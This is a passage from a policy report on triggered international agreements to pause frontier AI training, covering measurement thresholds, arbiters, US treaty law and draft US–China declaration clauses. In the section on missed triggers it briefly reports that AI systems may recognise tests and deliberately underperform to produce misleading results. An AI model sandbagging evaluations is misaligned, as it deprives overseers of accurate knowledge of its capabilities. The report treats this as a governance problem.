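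A small error near the threshold might not matter much. According to Anthropic, the share that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, an average of about four points a month. At that rate, a four-point error would move the trigger date by about a month. A dispute over whether to count tasks, working time or code could move it by much more, so governments would need to settle that question first.

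OpenAI uses a different measure. In September it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Nobody can convert that milestone into a percentage comparable with Anthropic's. An arbiter would have to apply one definition to every laboratory, including Chinese ones.

### False alarms and missed triggers

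Any test will sometimes flag a model that has not crossed a threshold or miss one that has. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose a test wrongly flags 5% of models below the threshold and detects 80% of those above it, and laboratories produce 20 models a year that are below the threshold. The arbiter could use this test alone or combine it with a second, independent test of the same quality.

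| Rule for a finding | Chance of at least one false alarm a year | Chance of missing a model above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| one test is positive | 64% | 20% |
| both tests are positive | 5% | 36% |
| either test is positive | 87% | 4% |

Requiring both tests to be positive prevents most false alarms but misses more than a third of the dangerous models. The figures also assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both depended on the same company records, one misleading record could make both wrong.

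The World Health Organization (WHO) has been criticised for acting both too readily and too late. In June 2009 it declared an influenza pandemic, which activated vaccine contracts that several governments had signed in advance. The virus proved milder than many had feared, and critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger. It declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa an international emergency in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported it, and an independent review criticised the delay.

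The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is more likely to miss a trigger than to raise a false alarm. Its co-chair Maria Ressa said that it was deliberately cautious and required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That rule is sensible for a report that has to persuade 193 governments, but the panel warned in July that by the time evidence on AI exists, it may be too late to act on it. The panel also described leading AI systems as increasingly able to recognise when someone is testing them and to produce misleading results. If a model deliberately did badly on a test, the panel would be more likely to miss a trigger, and adding similar tests would not help.

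Timing is another reason to expect missed triggers. Belfield points out that people often learn what an AI system can do only after its developer has finished training it, or even after release. A trigger based on capability might therefore stop the next training run but not the one that produced the dangerous model. This is why many proposals use computing power, which developers can estimate in advance, as a first filter.

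Scientists can estimate the chance that an AI trigger has been reached, but they have no special authority to say how bad a missed trigger or a needless pause would be. The decision to pause depends on both judgments. A government that considers a missed trigger nine times as bad as a needless pause should want a pause whenever the chance is above 10%, while one that considers them equally bad should wait until the chance is above 50%. The country with the leading laboratories would lose most from a needless pause, so it would probably want the higher figure.

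### Should scientists have the final say?

The best reason to let scientists decide is that governments would otherwise be judging their own case. Panel members could face pressure from their governments, but they would not have to defend a pause to voters or investors. Most governments would also struggle to judge the evidence, since the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models.

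Voting is also a weaker safeguard in a small agreement. OPCW members could outvote Syria and Russia because more than a hundred other states were taking part. If the United States and China made an agreement alone, any vote would be either unanimous or tied, so each would have a veto over the finding unless somebody else made it.

Opponents of giving scientists this power can point out that a pause would cost companies billions of dollars and might affect national security, and that nobody elected the panel. The United States has already objected to the UN panel, which is only advisory. While it was being appointed, an American representative said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Inquirer. The US government is therefore unlikely to let a similar panel halt American companies' training runs.

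The power to decide could also damage the panel's science. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that such scientific bodies lose authority if they fail to balance credibility with political legitimacy. If a finding could stop work at a country's laboratories, that country would care much more about who sat on the panel and might question members' motives. Bengio, for example, co-chairs the UN panel and helped to start the dialogues that proposed red lines for AI. A government facing an expensive finding would use this to question his motives, even though it does not make his judgement wrong.

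Governments could make the political choices themselves and let a scientific panel decide whether the trigger has been reached. They would agree in advance which test to use, how to score cheating, how certain the scientists must be and what happens after a finding. The scientists would then only apply the test. Governments could also keep a limited power to overrule them. The chemical weapons treaty has a rule of this kind for surprise inspections, which go ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council votes within 12 hours to stop them. Under a similar rule in a two-country agreement, a finding would take effect unless both governments rejected it.

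That arrangement would suit the 25% trigger better than the 40-hour one. An arbiter with access to laboratories' records could count research tasks today, if governments agreed on a definition, but it could not yet measure a 40-hour time horizon reliably. Both triggers would require access that is now missing. Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* notes that existing safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies choose to disclose. Governments could begin, as the seismologists did, with trial measurements that have no consequences. American and Chinese institutes might each apply the same scoring rule to a model that anyone can download and see whether their results agree.

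## What can a US president promise on AI without the Senate?

A US president can sign a political declaration on AI without asking the Senate, and can even conclude some binding agreements alone. A triggered agreement would be harder to carry out at home, because private companies train the most capable American models and no existing law clearly allows a president to order them to stop. Congress would probably have to grant that power before China could rely on an American promise to pause.

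### Four ways to make a promise

International lawyers call any binding agreement between states a treaty, but American lawyers reserve the word for agreements that the Senate approves by a two-thirds vote. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a report for Congress, describes three alternatives. Both houses of Congress can approve an agreement by statute, or the president can conclude a "sole executive agreement" on his own constitutional authority. Both count as executive agreements and bind the country internationally. The president can also make a political commitment, which is not legally binding.

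| Route | Vote | Force abroad | Force at home | How a later president can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | two-thirds of senators present | binding | equal to a federal statute, if courts can apply it directly | in practice, by giving notice under its terms |
| Agreement approved by statute | a majority in each house, usually with 60 senators to end debate | binding | equal to a federal statute, if courts can apply it directly | as the agreement and the statute allow; only Congress can repeal the statute |
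| Sole executive agreement | none | binding | usually yields to a conflicting statute | alone, under its terms |
| Political commitment | none | no legal force | none | alone, at any time |

Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90% of binding US agreements are executive agreements. The State Department weighs eight factors when choosing between a treaty and an executive agreement, including how far the agreement creates risks for the whole nation, whether it can take effect without new legislation, and which form Congress prefers. The first two would favour asking Congress about a pause in AI training. Courts rarely settle which form an agreement should take. When opponents challenged the North American Free Trade Agreement because the Senate had not approved it as a treaty, an appeals court held that the choice of form was a political question.

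An agreement can bind the United States under international law without being enforceable in American courts. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of about 50 Mexican prisoners whom police had not told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that they did not have to, because the treaties behind the ruling needed legislation before American courts could enforce them, and a presidential memorandum could not replace that legislation. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners, that August. Similarly, an arbiter's finding under an AI treaty could oblige the United States to stop its largest training runs while leaving American companies legally free to continue.

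### Arms control with and without the Senate

Nixon and Brezhnev signed two arms agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The Senate approved the first, a treaty limiting missile defences, by 88 votes to 2. The second, the SALT I interim agreement, froze the number of missile launchers for five years while the two sides negotiated a permanent agreement. Both houses of Congress approved it by joint resolution. The interim agreement is the best precedent for putting a temporary limit on AI into force by statute.

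The interim agreement expired in October 1977 with no replacement ready, and both governments said they would keep to it anyway. The Carter administration argued that it did not need Congress's approval because a statement of intent created no obligation. A binding agreement had become a political commitment, the reverse of the sequence in the stepping-stone claim.

Carter signed the replacement, SALT II, in 1979 but asked the Senate to postpone its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Reagan later observed the unratified treaty, then ended that policy without needing a vote or giving formal notice. In May 1986 he announced that the limits would no longer guide American decisions, and in November the United States exceeded one of them by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

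In October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, 19 short of the 67 needed to approve it. The United States had stopped testing in 1992, and later presidents of both parties kept to the moratorium. But this required fairly little sacrifice, because American scientists could maintain the existing weapons without explosions. A pause in AI training would require a much greater sacrifice.

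New START shows what a president may have to offer to win 67 votes. The Senate approved it 71 to 26 in December 2010, with every Democrat and 13 Republicans in favour. To gain Republican support, President Obama had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear weapons. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which Biden and Putin agreed to in 2021 without another Senate vote.

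### How Obama avoided the Senate on climate and Iran

Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016 by executive agreement. It requires countries to submit emissions targets and report on them, but not to meet the targets. In the final hours of the talks, American negotiators insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a clause on rich countries' targets, because a binding target might have required Senate approval.

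Trump took the United States out of the Paris climate agreement in November 2020, Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026. The first withdrawal took effect more than three years after Trump announced it, because a country could not give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and then had to wait another year. The second took only a year because the three-year period had already passed.

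The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 was a political commitment. Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Two months earlier, Congress had passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which required Obama to submit any deal for review, whether or not it was legally binding. During that review, he could not ease the sanctions that Congress had imposed.

The review act gave Congress a say but required the deal's opponents to pass a resolution of disapproval and, if Obama vetoed it, to override him with two-thirds of both houses. In September 2015 only 58 senators voted to end debate on the resolution, two short of the number needed, so the deal went ahead with the support of 42 senators. Trump withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits.

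In both cases Obama could keep his commitments under existing laws. The Clean Air Act let his officials regulate emissions, and the sanctions laws let him waive many of their penalties. A president who promised to halt private AI training would have no equivalent law.

### Does a cap on AI training limit "armaments"?

Congress has restricted presidents' freedom in arms control since 1961. Under section 2573 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, no action under that chapter "or any other Act" may oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except through a treaty or further legislation. Congress added the words about military significance in 1994; before then, the restriction covered any reduction or limit.

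A lawyer who thought the statute covered a cap on AI training would point to its purpose, which is to stop a president acting alone from bargaining away military strength. The most capable models can find weaknesses in computer networks and help plan operations, and the armed forces buy models from the same companies that sell them to the public. Trump told an audience that "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, so his administration would find it awkward to argue that a limit on the technology had no military significance.

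A lawyer on the other side would first argue that a general-purpose model that mostly writes software and answers questions is not a weapon, so it does not count as "armaments", and that the company that trains it is not part of the armed forces. Section 2576 of the same chapter also lists "armaments" separately from "technology with potential military application", which suggests that Congress considered them different. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second category also includes "weapons systems", which are plainly armaments.

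The result would probably depend on what the cap covered. A limit on models trained for the armed forces would be hard to keep outside the statute. A limit on civilian laboratories alone would have a better chance of staying outside it, but a government could evade that limit by moving its largest training runs into a defence programme.

A president has two ways around the statute. It restricts actions taken under an Act of Congress, so he might claim to be using only his constitutional powers. It also applies only to actions that *oblige* the United States, so a political declaration falls outside it, as Carter's officials argued in 1977. A president therefore has a reason to prefer a declaration, especially if he doubts that Congress would agree to anything stronger.

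### What presidents must report to Congress

Presidents have used that freedom widely. For *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), the law professors Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway compiled two databases of more than 3,000 non-binding US agreements. They found that such agreements had become more common and included many of the most important US commitments of recent years. Any total is uncertain because the executive branch had no central collection of the agreements, and neither Congress nor the public saw them systematically.

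Congress changed the reporting rules in late 2022. Since September 2023, the State Department has had to send Congress any non-binding instrument that could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on foreign policy, as *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* explains. It must also send any other non-binding instrument that the senior member of either party on the House or Senate foreign affairs committee requests in writing. The rules require only disclosure and do not give Congress a vote.

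The rule has a large exemption for instruments based on the powers of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. A written US–China arrangement on reporting AI incidents would probably have to go to Congress if the Treasury negotiated it, but might not if the Pentagon did. The rule may not cover the Shenzhen understanding on military AI at all, since neither government has published a text.

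Senators have worried about informal promises for much longer. In 1969 the Senate passed a resolution, with no legal effect, declaring that a national commitment should come only from action by both the president and Congress. It covered promises to use armed forces to help another country "upon the happening of certain events", so it was partly about triggered promises. The committee behind it warned of "commitment by accretion", in which presidents repeat a statement until the country feels honour-bound to act on it. People who hope that AI declarations will lead to firmer commitments are relying on much the same process.

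### Could a president order a laboratory to stop?

The main precedent is discouraging. In 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. In a concurring opinion that courts still use, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and at its "lowest ebb" when he defies Congress. An order to stop training AI models would be legally stronger if it rested on a statute, but the available statutes fit poorly.

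| Power | What it lets the president do | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | give defence orders priority, allocate materials and facilities, and demand information from companies | Congress designed it to support production, and nobody has used it to halt AI training |
| Voluntary agreements under the same act | let competitors cooperate on defence needs with protection from antitrust suits | no company has to join |
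| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | block transactions involving foreign interests during a declared emergency | the threat must come largely from abroad |
| Export controls | keep chips and other technology from leaving the country | they do not stop an American company from training a model at home |
| Control of federal computers and contracts | stop the government's own training runs and refuse to buy from a company that continues | a company could give up the contracts |

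Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs, until Trump rescinded it. The act could therefore plausibly be used to gather some of the information an arbiter needs, but requiring developers to report their work is a much smaller step than making them stop it. Most of the act also lapses unless Congress renews it. The emergency powers act has looked less promising since February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that it did not authorise Trump's tariffs. Judges might be equally reluctant to find that it allows a president to close a domestic research programme.

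The act's provision for voluntary agreements is useful because it could protect rival laboratories from antitrust suits if they jointly agreed to stop work. But the least cautious company could refuse to take part.

Congress could solve the problem by passing a statute that takes effect when a condition is met. It has written such laws for more than a century. The Tariff Act of 1890 let sugar, coffee and some other goods enter duty-free, but required the president to end the exemption for any country whose own tariffs he found "unequal and unreasonable". In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress had already chosen the consequence and the president only decided whether the condition was met. An AI statute could follow the same pattern, with a research-automation threshold as the condition.

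An international arbiter would complicate this. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties were not law that American courts could enforce. It feared that treating them as law would raise constitutional doubts about letting an international body make US law. Congress could avoid this problem by having the president issue the order after an international panel made its finding. But if the president were free to reject the finding, China would have reason to see him as the real arbiter.

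### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They committed themselves to four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical capabilities.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
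3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process.

The accord contains no capability threshold and no promise to stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could report on similar models using different standards. Axios's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

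The accord does not cover every large company. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, so a signatory that advertised an audit and never held one might face a case. That power would not help against a company that kept training, because none of the six signatories promised to stop.

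If Trump offered China a pause that relied on the accord, Xi would have to trust six companies as well as the US government, and hope that no other American company took advantage of the pause. Anthropic dropped its own pledge in February, which would give him little confidence.

The accord could still lead to something stronger. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and the auditors could gain skills that an arbiter needs. Congress might find it easier to require audits that the largest companies already conduct. But that would be a domestic law on auditing, and the order to stop would still have to be written.

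### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. From January they will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to The New Indian Express' *Democrats flipped nine US Senate seats*.

The result makes it harder for Trump to win approval for a treaty with mainly Republican votes. The 53 Republicans in the old Senate needed 14 Democrats to reach 67 votes, while the 44 in the new one will need 23. If the Democrats were united behind a treaty, they would need 11 Republicans, two fewer than voted for New START. But only the president can negotiate a treaty and send it to the Senate.

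The Democrats also cannot impose a trigger by statute on their own. They would need at least four Republican senators to end debate on a bill, and Trump has vowed to veto legislation from a Democratic Congress, according to CityNews' *Democrats win U.S. Senate, ending Republican dominance by harnessing voters' frustration* (2026). Overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. Trump already needed some Democratic senators to end debate on a bill putting an agreement into law, and from January he will also need Democratic votes for a simple majority in either house. A binding trigger backed by domestic law therefore still needs support from both parties.

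Divided government may make declarations more attractive to Trump, since his power to make political commitments is unchanged. Democrats will be able to investigate what he promises, as Associated Press' *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026) points out. Their senior committee members could already request non-binding instruments under the reporting law while in the minority, but as committee chairs they will also be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas.

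It is unclear how Democrats would use this influence on a deal with China. Some might support a pause as a safety measure, and others might attack it for trusting Beijing. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed shifting politics in Washington among the threats to better US–China relations.

### A dormant promise under a new president

A trigger agreed today might not operate until the next president takes office on 20 January 2029, and that president might not keep the promise. This happened with Richard Nixon's promises to South Vietnam. Before the peace agreement of January 1973, itself a sole executive agreement, he privately assured President Nguyen Van Thieu that the United States would respond "with full force" if North Vietnam broke it. Congress never accepted that commitment, and in August 1973 it cut off money for fighting in Indochina. Nixon resigned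 a year later. When North Vietnam broke the agreement with its final offensive in 1975, President Ford did not send American forces back.

A treaty would bind the new president until he withdrew from it, but withdrawing is easier than joining. Presidents have withdrawn from several treaties without asking the Senate, including the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which George W. Bush left in 2002. The Supreme Court declined to stop Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1979. In practice, a treaty protects against a change of president mostly by requiring notice before withdrawal.

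Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from a treaty that caps the computing power used in training. He reasons that the fastest-built large AI data centre took about four months, so members need to be able to leave in time to respond if a country outside the treaty starts building one. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in a study he cites.

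Suppose a new president gives notice of withdrawal on the day he takes office, and the arbiter finds on 1 March that AI systems have crossed the threshold. If laboratories have 30 days to comply, they must stop by 31 March, but they may restart on 20 May, when the withdrawal takes effect. The binding agreement would therefore lead to a pause of about seven weeks. Under a political declaration, the president could have avoided any pause without breaking the law. A longer notice period would help, as would a restriction on early withdrawal like the one in the Paris Agreement, but either might discourage governments from joining.

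The new president might instead claim that AI had changed too much for the treaty to apply. The Vienna Convention allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but normally only if the parties did not foresee the change. That argument would be weak against a triggered agreement, because its parties would have foreseen the automation of AI research and written the agreement to deal with it.

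A statute would better protect the domestic half of the agreement, because a president who left the treaty could not repeal the law ordering laboratories to stop. Congress could also restrict withdrawal from the treaty. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds Senate vote or an act of Congress, though no court has tested that rule.

But a president can decline to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business by 19 January 2025 or lose access to US app stores. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended that instruction for most of the year while he arranged a sale. An AI laboratory that kept training after the trigger condition was met might likewise break the law without penalty.

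## What would a declaration need to contain to lead to a triggered obligation?

A president with the legal power to stop American AI laboratories would still need an agreement on when to use it. Several researchers have described how governments might move from their existing declarations to such an agreement. Their proposals are clearer about the order of the steps than about what would make a government take the next one.

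### Routes from declaration to agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft agreement of fifteen articles. It also describes a detailed scenario with six stages for reaching the agreement and using the time it provides. The first four stages lead from a joint declaration to the agreement. The paper presents the scenario as hypothetical, not as a recommendation.

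| Stage | What would happen | What the United States and China had announced by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the two leaders rule out some uses of AI, including first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; officials start tracking chips | human control over nuclear launch decisions, but no promise on cyberattacks |
| 2 | secure channels, yearly confidential disclosures about important AI systems, advance notice of large training runs | a channel for AI incidents, but no disclosures or notices |
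| 3 | talks on binding limits, with trials of ways to check how chips are used | nothing |
| 4 | the agreement starts | nothing |

The incident channel, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares to a nuclear hotline, belongs to the second stage, so the two governments have begun that stage without finishing the first. The order probably matters little. A larger problem is that the plan has no dates or conditions for moving from one stage to the next, so the governments could exchange disclosures every year and never negotiate a limit.

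The agreement at the end of this route would also take effect immediately, without a trigger. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds systems that could automate AI research, whereas a research-automation trigger would impose limits only once such systems were in use.

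Writing in September 2024, Belfield expected much of the progress towards triggered obligations to come through the AI summits. He treated the Seoul ministers' plan to identify risk thresholds as the next step, after which governments would agree how to respond at each threshold and gradually turn those agreements into common standards. He compared this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors but which now carries out intrusive inspections. He also suggested a permanent secretariat to continue the work between summits and check that companies kept their promises. The summits never got a secretariat, and the Seoul plan lapsed.

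The comparison with the nuclear agency is weaker than it looks, because the agency's rules did not begin as a declaration. The agency was founded on a treaty, its statute, before it wrote any safeguards, and its rules later became more precise and better verified.

Scholefield and colleagues review the debate between supporters of treaties and supporters of soft law. One compromise is a framework convention, a treaty that begins with broad duties and adds specific ones later in protocols. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work the review discusses, warn that such a treaty could be too broad and recommend listing the likely protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them. A declaration could include a similar timetable.

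Scholefield and colleagues prefer a treaty, but they accept that it may require a change in how the public and policymakers see the risks. They consider procedures for reporting AI incidents crucial because people may respond only to concrete harm.

### Turning the Seoul sentence into a trigger clause

In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers at the AI Seoul Summit set out a plan to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". This wording can become a trigger clause in four drafts, each adding one element.

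China did not join the Seoul text, so the drafts below assume a joint declaration by the United States and China. The Straits Times reported in November that Trump and Xi were likely to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The drafts use "intend to" because they create no legal duty. The objections are predictions based on what each government has said and done.

Draft 1 adds a measure:

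> The United States and China intend to treat the risk from AI research automation as severe once AI systems lead half of the research tasks at any developer in either country. A system leads a task when it chooses the method and completes the work without a person redirecting it. The count includes work by models that a developer uses only internally.

The Seoul text lists possible criteria, including a model's capabilities, safeguards, foreseeable uses and reach. A government could use almost any of them to argue that a risk was not yet severe.

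The United States would object to this draft, because one of its companies might soon cross the threshold. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads kept growing at its 2026 pace, it would rise from 26% in August to 50% around February 2027. American negotiators might ask for 80% instead, or for a definition that leaves out routine engineering. China could accept the 50% threshold more easily, since its models are about seven months behind American ones by the estimate Finke uses.

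Draft 2 adds an arbiter:

> Both governments intend to give a panel of seven experts, every three months, a random sample of research records from their largest developers. Each government names three members, and those six choose the seventh from a third country. The panel announces whether any developer has reached the threshold.

China would probably object most strongly here, for fear that the research records would help the United States tighten its chip controls. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this concern by having a technical body test the models, while governments receive at most a summary of the results and no access to each other's models. The panel could likewise publish only the percentage. But three of its members would be American, and China would have to trust them not to pass on what they saw.

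The United States would dislike giving a foreign expert the casting vote, since it has refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies. It would still have more control over this panel than over a UN-appointed one.

Draft 3 adds a duty to consult:

> Ministers from both governments intend to meet within ten days of the panel's announcement. The government of the country where the developer works intends to explain what the AI systems are doing and which safeguards apply. The meeting goes ahead regardless of relations on other subjects.

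The Vienna Document's rule on unusual military activities works faster, in about four days, but troops can cross a border overnight, whereas a laboratory's share of automated research changes over weeks. China would object to the last sentence. It has suspended nuclear and maritime talks with the United States to protest American actions over Taiwan, and the sentence would take away that option. Without that sentence, though, the ministers might not meet during a crisis, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. American companies might worry that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, but a minister could describe the safeguards without describing the research.

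Draft 4 adds a date for negotiating binding terms:

> The two governments intend to open negotiations on a binding agreement within 30 days of a finding that a developer has reached the threshold, and by 1 March 2028 if the panel has made no such finding. They intend to finish negotiating within six months. The agreement would specify which training runs must stop, how each side checks compliance, and how much notice a state gives before withdrawing.

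With a fixed date, talks would open even if the panel missed a laboratory that had crossed the threshold. The United States would object that it rejects global governance of AI and that no president can promise what Congress will approve. The White House might offer to negotiate "at an appropriate time" instead, which would repeat the weakness of the Seoul text, where the deadline was only an ambition.

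A declaration with all four additions would have a trigger condition, an arbiter and some verification, but the governments would promise only to meet and then negotiate. AI systems could take over more of the research during the negotiations. Finke describes a similar choice in the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, in which states agreed to study the problem and left limits on emissions for later. That delay was more tolerable because ozone depletion was slow. For AI, Finke would impose limits at once and give a new organisation up to five years to propose conditions for relaxing them.

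Finke's order is safer, but it would require governments to start by accepting the limits they have so far avoided. As a compromise, governments could negotiate the binding text now and leave it unsigned, so that after a finding they would only have to decide whether to sign.

### How much time would negotiators have?

The time earlier agreements took suggests that it would be difficult to respond quickly if drafting began only after a finding. The table compares three of them with the growth of time horizons, METR's measure of the length of tasks AI models can complete. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that these horizons double about every four months.

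| From | To | Time taken | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 | 11 years | 33 |
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | Council of Europe treaty opens for signature, 2024 | about 5 years and 4 months | 16 |
| Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | Early Notification Convention, September 1986 | 5 months | about 1 |

None of these intervals runs exactly from a declaration to a treaty in force. The Stockholm Document was still non-binding, and the Council of Europe's treaty had not entered into force by late October 2026. The Chernobyl figure starts from the accident, but counting from the voluntary guidelines of January 1985, the convention took 20 months, or five doublings.

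Sixteen doublings multiply a time horizon by 65,536, which would turn 16 hours into more than a million hours, or over 500 years of full-time work for one person. Nobody could build a test with tasks that long, so the trend cannot be extrapolated literally. The rate is uncertain too. METR's trend for 2019 to 2025 was one doubling every seven months, which would give about nine doublings and 560-fold growth over the same period. Shortages of money, chips or electricity could slow the growth, while AI systems that do more of the research could speed it up.

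Even much slower growth would cause problems for a numerical threshold. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 10 hours when two governments propose a trigger at 40 hours. If the time horizon doubled every four months, a model would reach the trigger in eight months, probably before the governments had finished negotiating.

A limit on computing power would weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time their agreement starts. A percentage, as in Draft 1, is less likely to become obsolete because it cannot exceed 100. But its meaning could change as laboratories drop old kinds of research tasks and add new ones.

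A declaration should therefore specify who can revise the number and how often. In the MIRI draft, a technical body can change the thresholds unless an executive council, initially the United States and China, vetoes the change. A conference would review the whole agreement every three years, an interval that Scher and colleagues admit may be too long. Time horizons could double nine times between reviews. Scholefield and colleagues report other proposals to review compute thresholds every year or every couple of months.

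But each review would also give the leading country a chance to raise a threshold that one of its laboratories was about to cross. The two governments could let the panel lower the threshold by majority vote but require both governments to agree before raising it.

### Would laboratories stop just below the threshold?

A laboratory that knows the threshold can keep its work just below it or hide that it has crossed it. Finke expects that companies that want a limit lifted will likewise try to meet the formal condition regardless of its purpose. Nobody has yet defined levels of AI capability in a way that withstands gaming, which is one reason Finke prefers limits that are easier to verify.

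Stopping at 49% would be a partial success if people really led the other half of the research. The greater danger is that a laboratory might relabel its work by having an engineer make a trivial change to each experiment so that it counted as human-led. Random sampling, staff interviews and whistleblower protection would help catch some of this. The panel could also start examining a laboratory more closely at 25%, much as monitoring under the MIRI draft begins at a hundredth of the banned level of computing power.

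These checks would fail if a government concealed an entire project. Scher and colleagues point out that satellites can detect large data centres by their size, electricity supply and heat. But satellites cannot show whether people or AI systems are choosing the experiments inside.

### Would a weak first text fix weak terms?

Governments tend to reuse agreed wording, as the Council of Europe did with the OECD's definition of AI, so weak terms in a declaration could reappear in a treaty. Rules for amending the text can make those terms harder to strengthen. Scher and colleagues would require consensus to change the limits, which they defend as a protection against pressure to relax them, but this would also let one government block stricter limits.

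The Helsinki measures are good evidence that weak initial terms can become stricter. Shoker and colleagues argue that non-binding measures can grow more specific as AI develops, but note that states can also discard them easily. The Helsinki follow-up meetings kept the rules open to revision, and the date in Draft 4 would do the same here.

The governments could also make the 50% threshold expire on 1 March 2028 unless both renewed it. That would force them to reconsider a poorly chosen threshold, but it would also let a reluctant government drop the threshold simply by not renewing it.

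### Could a government ignore the duty to consult?

A government could ignore the duty, as Russia ignored Ukraine's questions in 2022. To discourage this, the declaration could add consequences that take effect without that government's cooperation. For example, if a minister did not attend, the panel could publish its detailed findings, and the other government could stop sharing its own laboratories' records.

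Trade would provide stronger pressure. Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips depend on compliance, and Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. The United States could ease its chip controls while China attended the meetings and restore them if it stopped. China could do the same with its exports of rare-earth metals, which American manufacturers need. However, more chips would help Chinese laboratories speed up the research that the two governments were trying to limit.

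Such penalties might persuade a hesitant government to attend, but a government that expected its laboratories to gain a decisive lead within months would probably accept the penalties and let the work continue.
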